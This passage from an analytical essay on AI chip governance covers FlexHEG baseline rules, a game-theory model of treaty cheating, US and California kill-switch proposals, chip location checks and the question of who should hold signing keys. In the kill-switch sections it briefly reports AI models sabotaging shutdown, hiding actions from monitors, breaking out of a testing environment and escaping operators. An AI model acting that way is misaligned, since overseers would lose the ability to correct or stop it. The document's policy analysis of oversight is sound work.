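The deadline would matter less if chips could still do useful work after their rules expire. Aarne and Petrie propose a baseline ruleset, a permanent set of restrictive rules that a chip would fall back on at that point. They compare it to a bill of rights.

Under the baseline, a chip could run any workload if its guarantee processor confirmed that the chip was in a small cluster with a slow connection to the outside. Larger clusters could run only workloads that the authorities had permanently approved, such as a particular finished model with its safeguards in place or a common scientific simulation. If A, B and C missed their deadline, a hospital could keep using an approved diagnostic model while large training runs stopped. A bloc would therefore gain less by threatening to let the rules expire.

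Aarne and Petrie think a generous baseline might even make extensions unnecessary. It could also make voting more acceptable, because an outvoted state could let its rules expire and use the baseline instead. But they doubt a major state would accept losing access to frontier research indefinitely.

The drawback is that a permanent right can't be corrected. If the software that measures a cluster has a bug, nobody can make owners install the fix. An approved model may later turn out to be dangerous. The size limit would become looser in practice as algorithms improved. If efficiency kept growing sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, after three years a small cluster could do work that once needed 216 times as many chips. A baseline would also weaken a pause like Buterin's, because approved models would keep running.

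### Rules about future rules

The baseline limits what governments can take away. davidad wanted to go further and let the rules restrict all later rules. Aarne and Petrie agree that this would ease fears about voting, but they don't know how to write "no future rule may favour particular states" in a form a chip could check.

A much simpler design is a ratchet, which allows the rules to become looser but never stricter. Designers could create one by leaving out forced updates, since owners would install only the versions that gave them more freedom. This would prevent anyone from adding surveillance to chips already in use, but also from tightening the rules in response to a new danger. Even if A, B and C all signed version 9, owners could stay on version 8. They could also refuse to fix a security flaw that let them break the rules.

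Aarne and Petrie think a ratchet might suit the aftermath of a major AI accident, if governments agreed the danger was real but didn't know how large it was. New chips could at first block all workloads above a moderate size, and the signers could then allow types of workload one at a time as they learned which were safe. Most existing chips would have no such restriction, so the new ones might go first to data centres that run approved models.

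Rivals could also avoid shared rulemaking. Petrie and colleagues describe binding commitments, in which owners place their own chips under a rule they can't cancel for a fixed period. Others can verify the commitment. Two states could take turns committing part of their chips, so that neither had to restrict all of them first. If each promised to renew well before its commitment ended, a missed renewal would warn the other. Neither would have a veto over the other's chips, but either could leave when its current commitment ran out.

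### The case for the veto

Aarne and Petrie also consider deliberately leaving the hostage problem unsolved. They think that because AI development could affect everyone's survival, requiring the consent of all major parties for it to continue might be justified. A group that could block an extension might use this power to demand stronger safety rules or a fairer share of the benefits.

They think this would work best if chips for research were separate from chips for running finished models. A refusal would then stop research, while hospitals and banks continued under baseline rules that kept their chips from being used for it. Signers would be less afraid to withhold a signature, which would help with a weakness of Buterin's plan. But if refusing did less harm, signers could also use it more easily for extortion. The separation is also hard to maintain, because finished AI systems now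 do part of the research.

Petrie and colleagues also describe the opposite rule, in which a licence from any one of several governments is enough to run a chip, so the chip stops only if all of them refuse. This strongly protects owners from political shutdowns, but it is nearly useless for enforcing a pause, because one friendly government could keep a developer's chips running.

### Whether rivals would keep the agreement

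The voting rules matter only if governments stay in the agreement. Aarne and Petrie examine this with a simple model of two powers that have agreed to limit AI. Each can keep the agreement or secretly break it to get ahead. Once the other power discovers the cheating, it leaves too, and an unrestricted race begins.

The model gives continued cooperation a value of 1. Winning the race is worth W. Losing it is worth nothing, and neither is a catastrophe that harms both sides, which happens with probability d. If there is no catastrophe, the side that cheated first wins with probability p. Cheating is then worth less than cooperation if

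W × (1 − d) × p < 1.

In Aarne and Petrie's main example, winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent. Cheating is worthwhile only if the cheater has more than a 74 percent chance of winning. They think fast detection would make such high odds very unlikely. They based the 10 percent partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median estimate for the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was 5 percent or more. They chose a higher figure because an uncontrolled race would presumably be more dangerous and could also lead to war.

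The result changes considerably with the assumptions:

| Value of winning | Chance of catastrophe in a race | Cheating pays if the chance of winning exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5 percent | 70 percent |
| 1.5 | 10 percent | 74 percent |
| 2 | 10 percent | 56 percent |
| 2 | 33 percent | 75 percent |
| 4 | 30 percent | 36 percent |

If winning is worth twice as much as cooperating, a small head start is enough to make cheating worthwhile. If winning is worth four times as much, each side would want to cheat even with equal odds of winning.

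That last case also reveals a mistake in the model's write-up. Aarne and Petrie state that cooperation is stable whatever the cheater's odds if d is greater than 1/W. With W at 4, a 30 percent risk would meet this condition, yet cheating would still be worthwhile. Their own inequality implies that d must be greater than 1 − 1/W, which is 75 percent here. Their main example doesn't depend on the mistaken formula.

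They acknowledge that losing to a rival is not as bad as extinction. If losing were worth 0.3, the threshold in the main example would fall from 74 to 68 percent. The model also treats cheating as all or nothing, but real governments might refuse a single inspection or quietly study ways around the lock.

A country that is ahead may not want to join. In the main example, if it had an 80 percent chance of winning, its expected payoff would be 1.08 from racing and only 1 from the agreement. It would join if it thought the risk of catastrophe was above about 17 percent, or if the weaker side offered concessions worth more than the difference.

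Aarne and Petrie conclude that an agreement based only on verification would probably be more stable than one with enforced rules. If one side cheats under verification alone, the other can immediately use its own unrestricted chips, so the cheater gains little. Under enforced rules, a side that had secretly prepared a way around them could pull ahead while its rival was still restricted. However, if a verification-only agreement collapses, both sides can immediately use all their chips in dangerous ways. Enforced rules would be safer if a few hours of cheating could be decisive, which Aarne and Petrie did not find plausible in 2025.

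The model can't determine how many signatures an extension should require. It has only two players, so it leaves out a third bloc that could side with either of them, and it omits the threat to withhold a signature as a deadline approaches.

### Keys, money and prototypes

Even a well-chosen voting rule depends on who holds the signing key. In *Resourced Authority*, Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026) design a vote for people affected by an AI agent, a system that acts on its own. Supporters and objectors contribute a special currency, and a formula favours broad support over wealth. For example, five supporters who each give 4 units outweigh one objector who gives 36. The vote produces a signed licence for the agent to use a certain amount of computing power. Chandra and colleagues stress that whoever holds the key that signs this licence is the real authority.

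They write about communities and companies, but the point applies equally to states. A chip can verify a signature but not whether anyone voted. If a general seized the office that kept bloc B's key, the chips would accept the general's signature as B's.

FlexHEG has received little funding for a system meant to bind great powers. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists a $4.1 million round funded by Jaan Tallinn, Blake Borgeson and the Future of Life Institute. The largest grants went to two companies, Earendil and Amodo Design. Longview Philanthropy announced another $2 million to $10 million for a wider range of chip-based controls in *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*. Petrie and Aarne estimate that an outside group would need $10 million to $100 million to develop a working version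 for leading AI chips.

The 2024 interim report described work on a proof of concept that used ordinary parts, cost less than $5,000 a unit and was not meant to meet all the security requirements. Petrie and Aarne also mention a prototype that measures a chip's power use. Their short sample code for voting counts valid signatures from different signers until it reaches the required number. The code doesn't handle expiry, extensions or conflicting signatures, which caused the problems for A, B and C.

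Petrie and Aarne had wanted large-scale deployment of FlexHEG by 2027, in time for the biggest new data centres. Writers in 2026 doubted whether the technology would arrive in time or cover enough. Ansari cites an assessment that calls remote enforcement through hardware "highly speculative" and "unproven". *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) favours FlexHEG but warns that older chips would keep running for years with few or no guarantees. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) argues that banning dangerous abilities may not reassure a rival, because an AI without them could still speed up research that leads to new weapons.

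Some supporters now emphasize verification. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, from the American think tank IFP, presents the hardware as a way for developers to prove that a model has passed safety tests, and for exporters to sell chips widely while keeping some assurance about their use. Companies could buy such hardware for their own reasons before rival governments agree on who should sign the rules.

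## Switches held by one authority: national laws, exported chips and treaty proposals

A government can create its own off switch without first agreeing with its rivals on who should sign authorizations. American lawmakers proposed several such switches in 2026. The most detailed bill requires AI companies to be able to turn off their own models when officials tell them to, but it doesn't cover chips.

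### Orders to AI companies

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. The bill covers AI systems whose developers used more than $100 million worth of computing power, at market rental prices. It applies to companies that offer such a system to outsiders through an online service and took in at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security, acting through its cybersecurity agency, would require these companies to be able to stop a model from answering, cut off its users and shut it down.

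The department could order a company to use these powers after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include a model sabotaging a lawful shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitor or pursuing a goal its developer didn't intend. They also include unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. The order must be proportionate to the incident, and *Reps Lieu and Moran introduce bill*, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, describes responses ranging "from initial slow down to a full shutdown".

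Before giving an order, the Secretary of Homeland Security must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence but doesn't need their agreement, and all three work for the President. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary of Homeland Security to reconsider and must obey the order in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order, and the Secretary must report to Congress. Most of the checks therefore come after the model has stopped. The bill could have required a second approval beforehand, as Britain's smart meters do for a command that cuts off a home's energy supply.

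A company that defies an order could be fined up to $20 million a day, and one that doesn't maintain the switch up to $2 million a day, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). At the higher rate, a company with the minimum $500 million in revenue would owe a full year's revenue after 25 days. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, that would take almost seven years. Against the largest developers, the department would probably rely more on its power to have the Attorney General take the company to court.

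The scheme depends on someone at the company carrying out the order. The listed actions don't clearly include stopping a training run. The bill also doesn't seem to cover a company that only publishes its models for others to download, because it runs no online service, or an army that builds a model for its own use. Lieu's immediate concern is advanced closed-weight models, which developers keep on their own servers. In August he urged Congress to act within the year because such models were already hacking other companies, according to Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026).

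Officials can already do some of this under older laws. Roll Call notes that the Commerce Department used export controls to temporarily keep people from using Anthropic's new models, about a month before one of OpenAI's models broke out of its testing environment in July. The bill would at least define the emergency and let the company go to court. PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* lists the bill as H.R. 9917, in committee.

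In September, Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, asked the Senate to advance his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, a faster procedure that any one senator can stop (The Express Tribune, 2026, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*). Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, objected, citing a need to understand AI regulation better (Bolt, 2026, *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill*). The bill could still go through the ordinary process, but senators expected no movement on it, on Josh Hawley's safety bill or on Bernie Sanders's plan to ban superintelligence (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) called the chance to legislate before the midterm elections "essentially shut". A week later, Sanders unveiled his bill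 to ban superintelligence, which would also create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

### California's recommendations

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an executive order on 18 September that asked experts to consider a shutoff but didn't require one, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). The order revived parts of a bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). The four experts he appointed also considered placing independent reviewers inside AI companies, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026).

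The recommendations, published on 18 November, would require companies to prepare ways to contain and shut down their models, and would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The state would use this power when a company refused to contain a dangerous system itself (Lost Coast Outpost, *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases*, 2026). Companies would also have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, so officials would hear about most emergencies while a shutdown could still help.

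None of this is law. Legislators can propose bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on shutdown authority. The proposals concern companies and their models, so California wouldn't need chip manufacturers' cooperation. Several of the largest AI companies are in the state, so its officials have more practical reach than most national governments.

### Which switch fits which incident

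*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains why these bills could work without touching the chip. People can interrupt an AI system at many levels, from the hardware up to the network connections through which it acts. Each level has an owner who controls the switch there and who may not be the developer. For example, the operator of a data centre can disconnect one chip or the whole building.

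If a criminal misuses a commercial model, the company can close the account or block the internet address. An AI agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may be running in several places, so several owners may have to take broader measures at once to stop it. Feldgoise and colleagues want officials to work out where the incident originates, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to check that it worked.

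A weekly lock on every chip does badly by this standard in most incidents. It is the most disruptive measure available, and if an incident began at a random moment, the chips could keep running for an average of three and a half days before their permission expired. A company could cut off its own model in minutes. But the lock doesn't require officials to know where the system is running or to find an owner willing to stop it, so it suits cases where the narrower switches have failed or where the danger comes from AI development everywhere rather than from a single incident. A government could sensibly want both kinds of switch.

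In practice, the national switch also works only within the country's borders. US officials can fine an American company, but they can't enforce their orders at a foreign government's data centre. Their main influence over such a data centre is that it may run on chips designed in the United States.

### Chips that have left the country

The United States controls exported chips mostly by deciding who may buy them. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule aimed at Chinese and other restricted companies that use data centres in third countries. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that sellers and data centres must investigate who ultimately owns their customers. Sales of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences, because the department thinks chips sent there are more likely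 than usual to end up elsewhere.

An export licence differs from the licences in Petrie's designs because the exporter needs it only once, for the sale. The chip then runs for as long as it lasts, whoever ends up with it. Location checks and remote switches are supposed to fill this gap, and in 2025 the idea of using them caused a dispute with China.

The dispute concerned the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened so that the company could legally sell it in China. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia said it expected to resume sales, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain what it called the risk of back doors in the chip. The regulator referred to calls in the US Congress for exported chips to report their location. It also said American experts had called Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology mature. The regulator published no technical evidence that the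 H20 contained either technology.

Nvidia denied it and five days later published the post that rejects kill switches in any chip. The post cites the danger from hackers and the history of the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in 1993. Clipper would have scrambled telephone calls while leaving officials a way to listen. Researchers found a weakness in it, buyers avoided it, and the government abandoned it. Nvidia accepts features such as remotely wiping a lost phone, because the phone's owner chooses to use them.

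China's complaint is weak evidence about the H20. Chinese officials also wanted companies to buy domestic chips, and in the following weeks they discouraged purchases of the H20, so accusing Nvidia served them whether or not they believed the accusation. But the episode shows that a mere proposal by American politicians to track chips was enough for a foreign regulator to treat them as if someone in Washington could turn them off.

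### Finding a chip and stopping it

The proposal behind the complaint was the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, with a matching bill in the House. As introduced, it would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require that advanced AI chips have a way to verify their location before they are exported. A seller who learned that a chip had been moved to an unauthorized place or tampered with would have to tell the department.

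A location check can work by timing a message. Suppose a trusted server in Singapore sends a chip a nonce, and the chip signs it and sends it back within 4 milliseconds. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the round trip is at most 800 kilometres and the chip must be within 400 kilometres of the server. An owner can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem further away, but can't speed up the signal. To make the chip seem closer, the owner would have to extract its private key and put it in another device near the server.

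A chip that fails this check, or never replies, keeps running as before, and the government learns only that it should investigate. In December 2025 Nvidia announced optional software that would let data-centre owners monitor their chips, including their location. This is consistent with the company's position on kill switches, because the customer installs the software and nobody can use it to stop the chip.

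The difference disappears if a chip must pass a location check to get its next licence. A smuggled chip would then stop working automatically, and so would any other chip whose check the authorities chose to fail. The 2025 bill doesn't require such a link, but it does require the Commerce Department to study further measures, including ways to change how illegally acquired chips function. A foreign buyer can reasonably read that as a first step towards disabling them, although an American legislator who only wanted to find smuggled chips could support the rest of the bill in good faith.

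### Why a foreign switch encourages domestic chips

A company and its government may react differently to a switch that a foreign state controls. Suppose foreign chips do as much useful work as the buyer needs, domestic ones at the same price do 60 percent as much, and both last four years. A buyer fears that the foreign government will switch its chips off halfway through their lives, with probability q. The expected work from foreign chips is then

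1 − q/2,

which is greater than 0.6 unless q is above 80 percent. A company that thinks the risk is 20 percent expects to get 90 percent of the work and buys the foreign chips.

Its government has more to lose, because all the country's foreign chips could stop on the same day, probably during a conflict with the country that controls them. That risk can justify subsidising worse domestic chips, or telling companies to buy them, even if the government doesn't expect a shutdown, as long as it thinks the possibility would weaken its position in a crisis.

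Satellite navigation followed this course. The US military, which ran GPS, deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate for years, until President Clinton ended the practice in 2000. Despite the US promise not to degrade the signal, the European Union built Galileo and China built BeiDou, partly because neither wanted to depend on a service that another country's armed forces could restrict.

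If a country made its own chips to escape a foreign switch, it would defeat the purpose of the lock, because those chips would lack the switch and the factories would remain after the dispute ended. If such factories supplied 20 percent of the world's new computing power, a pause could stop at most 80 percent of it in the long run. A one-sided lock is therefore most useful when it is new and unexpected, and loses value as buyers adapt. Buterin objects to one-sided controls on grounds of fairness and the danger of a race, and this loss of value is a practical reason to share his view.

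Advanced chips are hard to make, which slows this reaction. Both navigation systems took well over a decade to reach full service, and building them didn't require machines that only one company in the world can make. A state with no realistic prospect of making its own chips may accept a foreign switch, or buy from a supplier that doesn't require one.

### A pause run by a licensing authority

An international agreement could replace a lock imposed by one country with a shared rule and still leave one authority in charge. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, a 2025 proposal for a worldwide "Compute Pause Button", would have a central authority, either a national regulator or a treaty body, license chips. The authority would set how much computation each chip may do before its owner has to ask for more. Renewal could be automatic in normal times, but the authority could refuse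 it if the chip had moved to a prohibited country or come under the control of a prohibited owner, or if the general risk had become too high.

The proposal is meant to stop training runs that exceed a limit on computation, possibly 10²⁵ operations at first. An expert panel would lower the limit when tests showed that developers could reach the same ability with less computation. But a chip's count of its own operations doesn't show what the chips around it are doing. A chip running continuously at 10¹⁵ operations a second does about 6 × 10²⁰ in a week, so 10,000 chips could together pass the limit in less than two weeks while each stayed well within an ordinary weekly allowance. The same chips could also be used for those weeks to answer customers' questions, and the authority would need information from outside the chip to distinguish that from training.

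Licences are therefore only one part of the plan. An oversight body would track chips and chip-making equipment from the factory to the user. It would be modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, or on the organization that inspects for chemical weapons. Cloud companies would have to identify customers who rent large amounts of computing power. The proposal compares its technical controls, tracking and laws to the legs of a tripod because all three are needed.

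It does consider shared keys, but for a different purpose. Under what it calls model locking, chips would encrypt a model during training, and several parties might have to agree before anyone could run it outside an approved site. The developer could still use a dangerous model internally. Shared approval would probably do more good earlier, when the authority decides whether to grant a large training run its next licence, but the proposal leaves that decision to one body.

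### A treaty that relies on inspectors

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence would kill everyone. A draft treaty published with the book would have a new international agency monitor the production and use of AI chips, and doesn't depend on a lock. Its members could continue making the chips, using them and selling them to one another. Monitors could begin with the few factories that make the most advanced processors and the high-speed memory that AI chips need, then follow the parts through packaging, testing and assembly into servers. Today's AI chips are easy to tell from phone chips by their large memory and their circuits for multiplying tables of numbers.

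Countries outside the treaty couldn't buy the chips or the equipment for making them, although they might rent computing power from monitored data centres in member states. Members would normally get approval to buy chips, but approval for manufacturing equipment would be harder to get. Chips are useful for only a few years, whereas a country that built factories and then left the treaty could keep making chips for much longer. If production couldn't be monitored, the fallback would be to stop making AI chips altogether.

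Physical inspection has advantages over a lock. It can start with existing chips, including those that would keep running through Buterin's pause. With inspection, a jammed safe or lost key would not stop a hospital's computers. An inspector can also see that one data centre is breaking the rules and let the others continue.

But inspectors can't stop a government from leaving a treaty. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in December 2002, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next month and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. Other governments had nearly four years' warning and failed to prevent the test. A country that expelled inspectors from its data centres could resume forbidden training the same day, because it would already have the chips. Other members would have to respond with sanctions or force, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this could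 mean attacking a data centre.

If those chips also had a lock, they would stop when their current permission ran out, unless the country had found a way around it. However, a shared weekly message would suit this treaty poorly, because the signers couldn't withhold it from only the country that left. An inspection agency would want a separate licence for each data centre, which would give it the selective power that Buterin wants to deny his signers. Inspection is enough for such a treaty if other governments will act on a violation, so a lock matters most if they would hesitate.

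### Who could sign every week

Buterin doesn't name his three international bodies, and no existing international body has a mandate to authorize computing. The UN Security Council has the strongest legal powers, since it can bind every UN member. But a resolution needs nine of its 15 votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. Any one of those five could therefore stop the chips if keeping them running required a resolution, or prevent a pause if stopping them required one.

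Any such body would have to decide what happens when its members disagree. The IAEA's 35-member board usually meets about five times a year, so it couldn't debate each weekly message. It would probably tell its staff to sign automatically until the board voted to stop, which would take 18 votes if every member voted and a simple majority was enough. Alternatively, the staff could sign only while a recent board vote allowed it, in which case a divided board would shut down the chips. The second rule is closer to the purpose of a dead man's switch, but governments with large AI industries would surely insist on the first.

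The IAEA is the most obvious model because it already sends inspectors into places that governments consider secret. But its statute covers nuclear energy, and amending it requires acceptance by two thirds of its members. A 1999 amendment that would only enlarge the board still hadn't taken effect 25 years later. Changing the mandate of the OPCW, the chemical weapons organization, would be even harder, because any member can block an amendment to its convention by voting against it. For both organizations, a new treaty would be quicker than amending the old one.

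The OPCW's history also shows how a large state can influence an independent body. In 2002 the United States campaigned to remove its director-general, José Bustani, and the members voted to dismiss him. An international labour tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful, but he didn't get the job back. If he had held a signing key, his successor would have had it by the time of the ruling. The United States also pays about a quarter of the IAEA's regular budget, so the agency has to consider how the United States will react to its decisions.

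The International Committee of the Red Cross is a possible candidate for the body without military ties. It is a private Swiss organization with duties under the Geneva Conventions, and no government appoints its leaders, though it depends heavily on donations from governments. But it would have good reason to refuse the role. It works in war zones because all sides let it in, and a vote to stop a government's computers could end that access.

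A panel of scientists would have less to lose. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created an independent panel on AI with 40 experts, who are supposed to act in a personal capacity. The panel's job is to assess evidence, so it is suited to judging whether a pause is necessary, but it has no authority over anyone's chips and no guarded sites for storing keys. A new signing body could make that judgment instead and hire its own security staff.

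California's panel noticed a related problem with the auditors of AI companies. Lost Coast Outpost quotes Rif Saurous of the auditing nonprofit METR as saying that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies. The panel suggested that the state might assign auditors instead of letting companies choose them, and might pay for other public work with a surcharge on the auditors' fees. Signing bodies could similarly collect a fixed fee on every AI chip sold, so that no government could punish them by withholding its contribution.

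Governments can also put pressure on signers through sanctions. In 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on the prosecutor and several judges of the International Criminal Court in The Hague because of the court's investigations of Americans and Israelis. Sanctions can cut people off from banks and from American software companies, wherever they live. One government could apply the same sanctions to three signers with headquarters in Vienna, The Hague and Geneva, so separate locations wouldn't be enough to make them independent. A signer's key-holders would need legal immunity, equipment that doesn't depend on one country's suppliers, and colleagues elsewhere who could take over.

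The alternative to neutral bodies is to choose signers who openly belong to rival blocs, as in the proposal for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, and accept that the approvers will bargain with one another. Each bloc would then trust one signer completely and the others very little, whereas all blocs would moderately trust neutral bodies, if anyone could create them. It isn't obvious which is better, but rival signers have a practical advantage because they already exist and have guarded buildings and staff who can keep secrets.

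### Whether more signers would earn more trust

Take a country that is deciding whether to buy locked chips. It fears that a hostile signer will stop them, or will secretly let the country's rival run chips during a pause. Suppose it thinks a signer controlled by the rival has a 50 percent chance of abusing its position in either way over some period, and a neutral body a 10 percent chance. If the signers behave independently, the risks are as follows:

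| Who signs | Chance of a hostile shutdown | Chance of secret permission for the rival |
|---|---|---|
| The rival alone | 50 percent | 50 percent |
| One neutral body | 10 percent | 10 percent |
| The rival and two neutral bodies, all required | 60 percent | 0.5 percent |
| The rival and two neutral bodies, any two required | 10 percent | 10 percent |
| Three neutral bodies, all required | 27 percent | 0.1 percent |
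| Three neutral bodies, any two required | 3 percent | 3 percent |

These probabilities are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact values. If everyone must sign, adding signers almost eliminates secret permission but makes a hostile shutdown more likely. A country worried mainly about having its chips shut down would be slightly worse off under a 3-of-3 rule that included the rival than if the rival alone signed. It would be much better off if any two of the three signatures were enough. One neutral body would protect it as well as that two-of-three rule, so having several signers matters less than having signers the rival doesn't control.

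The table leaves out Buterin's shared message, under which a hostile shutdown would stop the rival's chips too. Even with a single signer, that might greatly reduce the 50 percent. The three signatures in his scheme guard mostly against secret favours, while the shared message guards against selective shutdowns. China's complaint in 2025 was about selective shutdowns, so extra signatures on separate licences for each chip would have done little to address it.

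Clipper gave each of two agencies, one in the Commerce Department and one in the Treasury, half of the key needed to listen to a Clipper phone, so neither could listen alone. This didn't reassure the public, let alone foreign buyers, because both agencies belonged to the government that wanted to listen. The three American officials in the AI Kill Switch Act would reassure foreign buyers just as little, even if the bill required all of them to agree.

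The internet's root is a more encouraging case. The US government oversaw it and rarely interfered, but other governments resented the arrangement, and the US gave up its role in 2016. Officers from several countries now help to guard the root key, and nearly the whole world still relies on the same root. Trust isn't complete, since Russia passed a law in 2019 to prepare its own national system. The root is also an easier case than chips, because nobody asks its officers to consider shutting it down.

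Both cases concern keys that people knew about. The Chinese regulator alleged a feature that Nvidia hadn't disclosed, and no arrangement of signers can prove that such a feature is absent. Adding a lock might even strengthen the suspicion, because the chip would then contain circuits whose known purpose is to stop it, designed by a company subject to American law. A government that suspects a hidden fourth key will want to take the chips apart, see the design files and watch the factory. If it can't, it still has the same reason to make its own chips.
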